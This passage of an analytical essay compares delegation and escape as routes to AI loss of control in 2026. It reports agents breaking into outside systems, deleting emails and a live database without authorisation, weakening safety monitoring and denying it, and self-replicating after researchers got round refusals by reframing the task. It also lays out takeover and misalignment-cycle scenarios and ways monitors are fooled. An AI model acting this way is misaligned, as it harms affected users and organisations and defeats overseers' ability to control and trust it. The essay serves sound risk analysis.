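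Anthropic's attempt to recreate its own incidents supports the same conclusion. In one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do to a real target.

The test-based explanation also doesn't fit well with how the first message board began. A critique on OODA Loop's *What Happened* points out that OpenAI's models built it during training, not during a hacking test. One of the early agents was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open some links, and the one that left the note on 12 May was missing a protein database. Nobody had asked either of them to break into anything. Both tasks were effectively impossible, however, so this history is evidence for blaming impossible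 tasks rather than hacking tests.

Training seems to have helped create these tendencies. OpenAI found that during one run that contributed to its research model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't meant to touch, and that training rewarded some of this behaviour. Anthropic says it tried to produce the effect on purpose by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated scenarios, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding cheating can produce behaviour like that seen in July, although another AI model was simulating the computers that the trained model attacked.

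Both readings are partly right. The faulty tests let agents reach real targets, and the agents' dispositions affected what they did there. Better settings help enormously, but they don't remove the disposition. If OpenAI's hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Those seven would have had far fewer posts on their message board and might have achieved very little. But if a company ran a hundred times as many agents, the same rate would again produce about 700 attackers.

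### What the companies chose to disclose

Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence. In late July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a long technical report a month later, but it has withheld some information about how it trained and used the model behind most of the attack. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript and initially held back the other transcripts to protect the organisations involved.

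Some incidents could easily have stayed unknown. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour by August. The number of known incidents depends on who has looked and what they have agreed to publish, so a company that has reported none isn't necessarily safer than one that has reported four.

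Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts, many from outside cybersecurity, found no further cases of similar severity, which is somewhat reassuring. But a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and an AI reviewer can make mistakes. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's monitors didn't flag an attack by Mythos 5 because Mythos 5's reasoning had persuaded it that the attack was happening in a simulation. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake across many transcripts.

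### Did any of the agents want to be free?

The incidents show that agents will sometimes cross clear limits, and even break into other organisations' systems, to finish a task. They provide much less evidence that agents want to escape human control. Wijk and colleagues sorted the motives of 100 attackers into categories that included the scorer, task solutions, useful credentials and helping peers. No category concerned getting away from OpenAI or continuing to run after the test.

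Agents sought resources, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Two thirds of those 100 attackers showed interest in credentials or infrastructure for general use, and Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number it needed to open an email account. But they sought these resources for the task at hand. Mythos 5 stopped looking for money once it found an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number.

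Some agents agreed to end their own runs. One that still had a very large computing budget gave it up for an experiment after other agents pressed it to. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that valued its own survival above everything would be very unlikely to agree. This is weaker evidence about whether the model as a whole values its survival, since other copies were still running.

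Some of what the agents left in OpenAI's systems remained after they had stopped running, and later agents found it. One group rediscovered the message board after 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material stored by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. To prevent this, OpenAI needed to find and remove what the original agents had left, as well as stop them. It had shut down the main model's family by 23 July, apart from one little-used version that it found six days later.

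The incidents also provide little evidence about whether agents would resist being shut down, because hardly any of them had the chance. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped without warning, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one posted a note to tell the others that its credentials no longer worked.

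## Which capabilities each account requires

To escape, an AI agent needs abilities that employers wouldn't look for, such as hiding its plans and surviving an attempt to shut it down. The delegation account requires much less, because people hand over long tasks once agents are useful, cheap and trusted enough. A company could then become unable to take its work back even if none of its agents learned to deceive anyone.

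| Capability | Delegation | Escape |
|---|---|---|
| Completing long tasks | Needed, because it makes large handovers worthwhile | Needed, because an escape is itself a long task |
| Judgement on open-ended questions | Needed for major decisions, though people may hand these over too early | Needed to anticipate how operators will respond |
| Low cost | Needed | Matters only if the agent has to pay for its own computers |
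| Situational awareness | Not needed | Needed to work out who is watching and what they would stop |
| Deception | Not needed | Needed wherever operators monitor closely |
| Computer intrusion | Not needed | Needed unless operators have already granted enough access |
| Self-replication or another means of survival | Not needed | Needed to outlast a shutdown |
| Coordination with other agents | Useful | Often needed |

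The table leaves out trust because trust depends on people as well as agents. People can trust an agent more than they should, so a handover can go wrong even if the agents are only capable enough to be convenient.

### How long a task agents can handle

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rates on software tasks of different lengths. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's predicted chance of success is

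1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is its 50% time horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks, but reaches 95% only on tasks of less than 40 minutes.

METR estimated a time horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks and the best models were close to solving the whole set. In January, Cotra had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. METR has warned since May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

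The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have required little improvement in capability, but this doesn't apply to the more recent growth beyond half an hour.

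In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

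This unevenness is a problem for anyone deciding what to delegate, because a company that trusts an agent for its coding record might also let it make research decisions, though it is much worse at those.

An agent with a 50% success rate may still be reliable on some tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who learn which tasks an agent handles reliably can delegate those and keep the others. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so an agent may do worse on ordinary work, which is usually messier.

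### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more direct evidence about delegated work. In October, agents needed no human intervention to complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so agents may have improved by more or less than these figures suggest.

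From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code that serves models. They probably finished some of the other coding tasks with help, although Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats them all as failures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

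An agent can be worth using even if it usually fails. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes her half an hour. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, delegating it costs her on average

0.5 + (1 − *p*) × 3 hours,

where *p* is the agent's success rate. At 46% this comes to about 2.1 hours, and even at 25% it is 2.75. Leaving aside the price of the agent, she saves time whenever *p* is above about 17%.

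This assumes that she notices every failure. If she missed a fifth of them, an agent with a 46% success rate would leave her with hidden faults in about 11% of tasks. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time would reduce this to 2% if she kept checking as carefully. But if she trusted it enough to stop checking, 10% of tasks would have hidden faults, almost as many as with the worse agent.

People can also become attached to agents long before the agents are reliable. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, according to EconoTimes. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that taking the work back would already be painful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, so "cheap enough"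 evidently means that the price is low relative to what the agents provide.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. But OpenAI's researchers already rely on agents that fall short of such a standard.

### How strong is the evidence for the abilities behind escape?

For escape, the most systematic review is by Uuk and colleagues, published in October 2026. They listed eight properties from published accounts of how AI systems could seek power, then graded the evidence for them in 19 studies. Four correspond closely to steps in an escape: situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it's in), strategic deception, autonomous replication and self-preservation. The others are agency, persuasion, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation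 (learning a wrong aim from accurate rewards, as the key-collecting agent did). Computer intrusion and coordination between agents aren't on the list as separate properties.

Three members of the team independently scored each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that recognises a test might understand its situation, or it might have memorised the questions.
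- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. An experiment on resisting shutdown, for example, leaves out quieter forms of self-preservation such as hiding abilities.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, the study counted as strong evidence for or against the property if most scores were "reasonable", and as weak evidence if most were "proceed with caution". Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 ratings. Uuk and colleagues also estimated how stricter or more generous raters would have judged each property.

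| Property | Studies for / against | Strict raters | Actual judgement | Generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
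| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", because they made no stronger judgement in favour of any property. They didn't combine the eight judgements mathematically, since nobody knows how the properties interact or whether all eight together would be enough.

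"Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. If the evidence that a bridge is unsafe is weak only because nobody has inspected the bridge properly, drivers can't conclude that it's safe.

External validity was the main weakness, and no study scored "reasonable" on it. In one experiment on 16 models, for instance, a harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers can't responsibly get much better evidence on the most dangerous properties, because doing so would mean letting models act in realistic conditions. The incidents of July 2026 came close to being such experiments by accident.

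The review covers none of this. It assesses models from mid-2025 or earlier, and its search for studies ended in August 2025. It also leaves out delegated and passive loss of control, so its rating applies only to escape and can't show which account is more likely.

The judgement on autonomous replication seems too cautious even for mid-2025. One study found that a model could copy itself and another found that models fell short, so the evidence was "speculative" under the team's rules. But the question was what AI systems could do in the near future, so one model's success should count for more than another's failure.

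### Awareness and hidden planning

Situational awareness is the only property for which the judgement reverses depending on how strict the raters are. Only one study in the review provided strong evidence of any kind, and that evidence was against situational awareness. An agent can still cause harm with little situational awareness, as Mythos 5 did when it mistook the real internet for a simulation. Such mistakes would make a lasting escape harder, because the agent would have to know which of its actions its operators could see.

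To take control, an AI would also have to plan without revealing the plan, but most models still do their difficult reasoning in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what a recent OpenAI model can do without writing out its reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). The model can probably complete half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had previously forecast that models would reach half an hour only by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all of their tasks.

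A skilled person would probably need much more than 40 minutes to work out a plan to evade a company's security team, but might need only a moment to decide to leave a shortcut out of a report. Monitors that read written reasoning could therefore start to miss small deceptions long before they miss large ones.

### Can an agent copy itself?

Researchers began by testing the parts of self-replication separately. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, covered four of them: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the files that make up the model), installing them on other computers, and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but it only had to succeed once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time can score above 50% this way.

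Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agents had to find a weakness in a web application, use it to take over the server, copy a model's weights there and start the model. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it didn't refuse. Opus 4.5 reached 16% in the same test, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% nine months after Opus 4. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These models installed Qwen, a model whose weights are public, instead of copying themselves, because their own weights were on their developers' servers. But Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single AI chip, copied itself in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse.

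GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 attempts, and counting these as failures lowers its success rate to 15%. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and Air and colleagues could get around their refusals by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on a computer in Canada and, without further help, spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes. In repeated trials with a larger Qwen model, the second step of the chain succeeded 9% of the time and the third 6%. The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. At a 6% success rate, each copy would need at least 17 attempts, but at 33% four would be enough. A successful attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make 17 attempts within a day if it had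 enough targets.

An agent trying to copy itself across the internet would struggle to find vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues consider the likely main obstacle. In the experiment, the agents knew which server to attack. Each server had one easy weakness and no defences, and the login details were stored where real applications rarely keep them. An agent built on one of the most capable models would also have to steal its own weights, or leave behind a weaker model that might not share its aims.

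The agents had been told to replicate, so the experiment tested only their ability to do it. In AISI's tests, models' success rate at replicating rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no model try it spontaneously. A criminal could still release a self-copying agent on purpose. Yet according to Air and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer treat self-replication as a capability that triggers safeguards.

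Agents don't always need to copy themselves to survive. A rogue deployment inside an AI company could use the company's own computers, where the weights are already running.

### Why a capability test can fail to tell the accounts apart

In the replication test, the earlier Claude models broke in reliably but struggled with later steps. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its attempts but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.5 also took control every time, and usually failed at getting the copied model to run properly. Opus 4.6 did much better, mainly because it was better at setting up a model on a server, which is the kind of work a company might want to delegate.

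The ability to complete long tasks contributes to loss of control in both accounts. A more reliable agent gets longer assignments with fewer human checkpoints, and could get through more steps of an escape before making a mistake. Uuk and colleagues count METR's original research on time horizons as evidence of agency, one of their eight properties, while a manager could take the same research as a reason to delegate more. Persistence and teamwork are also useful to employers, and OpenAI had trained both into the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

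Suppose a new model completes a software project that would take a person 40 hours. If this result was 90% likely under each account, it would leave the odds between them unchanged, because Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.9. The result might make loss of control more likely overall, but it wouldn't show whether humans would hand control over or have it taken.

Tests of stealth or survival are more informative when models fail them. A model that can't hide or survive a shutdown is unlikely to escape for long, but people can still delegate more and more work to it. If a later model passes, escape becomes more plausible, while delegation remains as possible as before.

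Even self-replication can be part of an agent's job. One test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) asks an agent to balance the load on a service that runs AI models. An agent that starts another copy of itself when demand rises may be doing what its operators want. It is acting against them if the copy breaks a limit they have set, though it needs the same skills and may run the same commands.

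## How granted authority and unauthorised action combine

Some AI agents misuse access that people have given them, which fits neither account neatly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026), although the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only an attempt to delete them. Yue couldn't use her phone to stop the agent and had to run to the computer it was working on.

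Yue had given the agent access to the inbox, so it didn't need to break into anything. But she had kept the decision to delete for herself. The agent made that decision without her approval, and she objected as soon as she saw what was happening.

### A test inbox and a live database

Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, which persuaded Yue to trust it with her real one, which was much larger. When the record of an agent's work grows too long for its model to handle, the software replaces it with a summary. Yue believes her instruction got lost this way. If so, the test couldn't have revealed the fault, because the record never grew long enough. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

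When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, so the reply reveals little about what information it had while it was deleting. The reply is therefore weak evidence against her explanation, although it seems to contradict it.

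Two months later, another agent did far more damage with access that nobody had knowingly given it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent made by Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

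To do this, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the live database with a single command, which took nine seconds. The backups seemed to be gone too. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. He complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data and gave users 48 hours to undo deletions made by programs, as it already did for deletions made by hand.

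Crane published what he called the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and listed the safety rules it had broken. An explanation that a model writes afterwards, at its user's request, is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent's actions are better evidence. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the job.

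An agent can therefore have access that its user knows about but hasn't authorised it to use, as well as access that its user doesn't know about. Yue knew that OpenClaw could delete her emails and had told it not to. Crane didn't know that anything on his computer could delete the database. A company that tracks only what it has decided to delegate would miss the access that made Crane's case possible.

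Agents can also use ordinary permissions against people their task was never about. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent built on OpenClaw that submitted code to a software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code because an AI had written it. The agent then looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of behaviour in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The team, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their users' instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel and healthcare. For each task, they specified what the user asked for, what would count as completing it, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, an agent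 was allowed to consult a programming forum about an error but not to post there from the user's account.

The agents worked in a simulated environment that deliberately left unauthorised actions possible. They could always complete the task without taking any, and they could consult a simulated user who refused any proposal that went too far. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, in its worst.

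The rate in everyday use is probably much lower, because the researchers built their tasks around situations that had already led agents to overstep. If one everyday task in 50 involved such a situation, and agents overstepped only then, they would overstep in about 0.4% of tasks. For a person who delegated 20 tasks a day, that would be about once every 13 working days.

The benchmark could also miss some overstepping, since it counts only the unauthorised actions that the researchers listed for each task. Its tasks had a five-minute limit, whereas an agent that works for hours has many more opportunities to exceed its instructions. The scoring seems reliable. A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authorisation.

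More capable agents won't necessarily overstep less. Configurations that completed more tasks were no better at staying within bounds, and extra reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, from 19.3% at low effort to 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

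Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of a request. Their results support this only weakly. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agents consulted the user before finishing in just under a third of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents that ask may be more cautious anyway.

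### When misaligned agents build their successors

Agents inside an AI company can influence the models that succeed them, because they write research code, generate and filter training data, and help supply the rewards used to train new models. Pistillo and colleagues describe how this could start a "misalignment cycle". A company hands research to an agent without realising that it is misaligned. The agent corrupts its successor's training, for instance by tampering with the data or with the model that scores answers, and sabotages the tests that might have exposed the problem. The company then deploys the successor, which is more capable and also misaligned, and the cycle repeats.

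In this scenario, the company grants the agents access at every stage, so none of them has to break out. But the company would object if it knew how they were using that access.

The company could easily make the first mistake. Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model called Hacker-Opus, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from production models. The consequences would be worse if agents also made the larger decisions, because the agents could steer the company towards kinds of model that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste time and computing power.

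But each new generation gives the developers another chance to notice the misalignment. Suppose a misaligned generation has an 80% chance of passing on its aims, and the developers have a 30% chance of catching the misalignment each time. If these chances are independent, the misalignment would survive five successions only about 6% of the time. If sabotage cut the chance of detection to 5%, it would survive about 25% of the time. Tests that agents can't tamper with therefore matter a great deal, even if they often miss the problem.

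A milder version of the cycle could happen by accident. An agent that cheats when building a scoring model could produce one that rewards cheating, without meaning to influence its successor. Traits can also spread unintentionally through training data, as Microsoft's Sydney persona did to later models. Accidental flaws would be easier to find because no agent would be hiding them.

### When a hidden deployment grows through delegation

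In August 2026, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, Ajeya Cotra described in a personal essay how a similar group of agents might eventually take over. They would first escape control by setting up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. They would then compromise the company's security and monitoring, draw in newer models, and try to make those models serve the group's interests. The newer models would further conceal and expand the deployment.

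Meanwhile, the company would keep handing over work. Eventually the rogue group could control both the company's operations and the development of its future models. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on those systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, by February 2027. She wasn't predicting a takeover by then, but she wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

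That comparison is hard to assess because it puts very different achievements on one scale. The agents had shown that they could cooperate in large numbers and break into another company, but not that they could stay hidden from people looking for them or that they had a goal of continuing to run after the test. Cotra acknowledged that they hadn't tried very hard to be stealthy, but thought they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. The incident didn't test this, and METR had judged a few months earlier that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust.

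Later evidence makes one of her steps look more realistic. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them had denied it. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that this happened during routine coding and that the reason was still unknown. Agents will sometimes switch off a safeguard, but there is no sign that these agents did it to protect a rogue deployment.

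The table compares both sequences with what people had observed by early December 2026.

| Sequence | Step | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment cycle | A company hands research work to agents | Observed |
| Misalignment cycle | Some of the agents are misaligned | Observed as cheating and unauthorised attacks, but not as a lasting hidden aim |
| Misalignment cycle | An agent corrupts its successor's training or tests | Forecast |
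| Misalignment cycle | Misalignment persists as each generation becomes more capable | Forecast |
| Cotra's sequence | Agents establish a lasting, hidden deployment | Forecast, though METR judged small and fragile ones plausible in early 2026 |
| Cotra's sequence | Agents compromise monitoring | Observed during ordinary tasks, but not in defence of a rogue deployment |
| Cotra's sequence | The group draws in newer models | Forecast |
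| Cotra's sequence | The company delegates to compromised systems until the group controls it | Growing delegation observed, the rest forecast |
| Cotra's sequence | Agents seize power from governments | Forecast |

The closest thing to recruitment so far happened in July, when agents running on a different OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left behind. There is no evidence that the earlier agents were trying to build a group that would outlast them.

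Most of the steps observed in both sequences require no long-term plan. Companies delegate because it saves time, and agents cheat or disable safeguards while working on a task. For the forecasts to come true, agents would have to pursue an aim across many tasks and several generations of models.

### Are the two accounts one process?

Both sequences combine a handover with unauthorised action, so one could argue that the two accounts describe a single process. The main argument is that the access people grant largely determines how much harm a misaligned agent can do. Pistillo and colleagues compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that could design new models. The first makes only operational decisions about efficiency, while the second could influence how a successor is trained and tested.

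Delegation can therefore cancel out improvements in agents' behaviour. Suppose an agent oversteps in 2% of its tasks and each incident costs $500, so the expected cost is $10 per task. Better training cuts the rate to 1%. If this reassures the company enough to grant wider access, and each incident then costs $5,000, the expected cost rises to $50 per task. Good results on a test inbox similarly led Yue to connect one that mattered.

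Unauthorised action can also turn into granted authority. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the overstepping happened in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. If an agent archives the right emails without asking, its user may be pleased and let it carry on. After a few months she has handed over a decision she had meant to keep, without choosing to.

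But granted access doesn't firmly limit what an agent can do, because the agent may acquire more. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that OpenAI's agents were supposedly unable to reach the internet but did so anyway, then used credentials that OpenAI had never given them. The access OpenAI had granted still mattered, since it included plenty of computing power and a shared service. OpenAI has since introduced more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. Even a company that delegates very little could have a model escape during testing.

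The single-process view has even more trouble with gradual disempowerment, which, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, doesn't require a misaligned agent. An agent that never exceeded its authority might speed up disempowerment, because people would have fewer reasons to keep work for themselves.

The two accounts are better understood as dangers that make each other worse, especially inside AI companies, where agents help build later agents. Similarly, a bank can fail because honest staff make too many bad loans or because an employee steals from it. Weak controls make both more likely and let a thief take more, but the bank could still fail from bad loans even if it caught every thief.

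## Which warning signs each account predicts

Delegation and escape make each other worse, so many warning signs would appear whichever danger was growing. Distinguishing the two dangers requires observations that are likely under one account but not the other. If a company's engineers could no longer review code without AI, that would fit the delegation account even if its agents had never broken a rule. An agent copying itself to a rented server would fit the escape account, even at a company that had delegated very little.

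| Observation | Delegation account | Escape account |
|---|---|---|
| Staff catch fewer of the agents' mistakes | Predicted | Not predicted, though it would make an escape easier |
| Staff can't do the work without AI | Predicted | Not predicted |
| Companies keep fewer decisions for people | Predicted | Not predicted |
| Agents acquire money, accounts or computers that their task doesn't need | Not predicted | Predicted |
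| Agents resist shutdown or keep running after their task ends | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Agents work longer between human checkpoints | Predicted | Fits, because it gives them more opportunity |
| Agents misuse access they already have | Fits | Fits |

The delegation account would look weaker if agents did more of the work while people still found mistakes as well as before, rejected bad proposals, and took work back when it went badly. The escape account would look weaker if capable agents repeatedly had real chances to gain lasting access and ignored them. This is hard to establish because an agent may ignore a chance it suspects is a trap.

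The UK AI Security Institute's test fits both accounts. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, attributes the attacks to access that was broader than the agents' authority. Someone worried about delegation would agree, while someone worried about escape would point to the deception. Testers could separate the two explanations by repeating the challenge with narrower access. If the agents then failed without looking for a way round the limits, the broad access was mostly to blame. If they did look for one, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, the problem would lie more with the agents.

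The OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a software maintainer is also ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) calls the case a real-world warning sign because the agent was trying to coerce the maintainer into accepting its code. But the agent needed only the ability to publish a post, which many people would give an agent without hesitation.

### Can people still catch mistakes?

Most published figures on delegation count how much agents do, such as the share of code they write. Pistillo and colleagues argue that these figures are becoming uninformative because agents produce so much. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Any ratio of AI to human output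 for this project would look extreme, whether or not people still directed the work.

Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring how well people still review AI agents' work. A company would plant flaws throughout that work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport security staff see fictitious weapons projected onto live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

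Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. Its monitors flag 80 and reviewers recognise 60 of those, so 40 get through. A year later, better monitors flag 90, but overworked reviewers recognise only 45, so 55 get through. A report on the monitors alone would show progress, although the company had become worse at catching flaws.

Apollo's team has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Such a test would probably overstate how well reviewers normally do, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. Even if reviewers caught all 20 flaws planted in a small test, they could still be missing up to about 14% of similar flaws, at 95% confidence.

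### How long people take to step in

Another proposed measure is the time from an agent's action to a human correction, including the time it takes for a monitor to flag the action, a person to review the flag and someone to fix the problem. Pistillo and colleagues illustrate it with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have shortened it only slightly.

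A sudden rise in flags could make the delay much longer. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. Clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but at ten times their usual pace they would still need ten weeks. To finish in a day, they would have to work at 700 times their usual pace.

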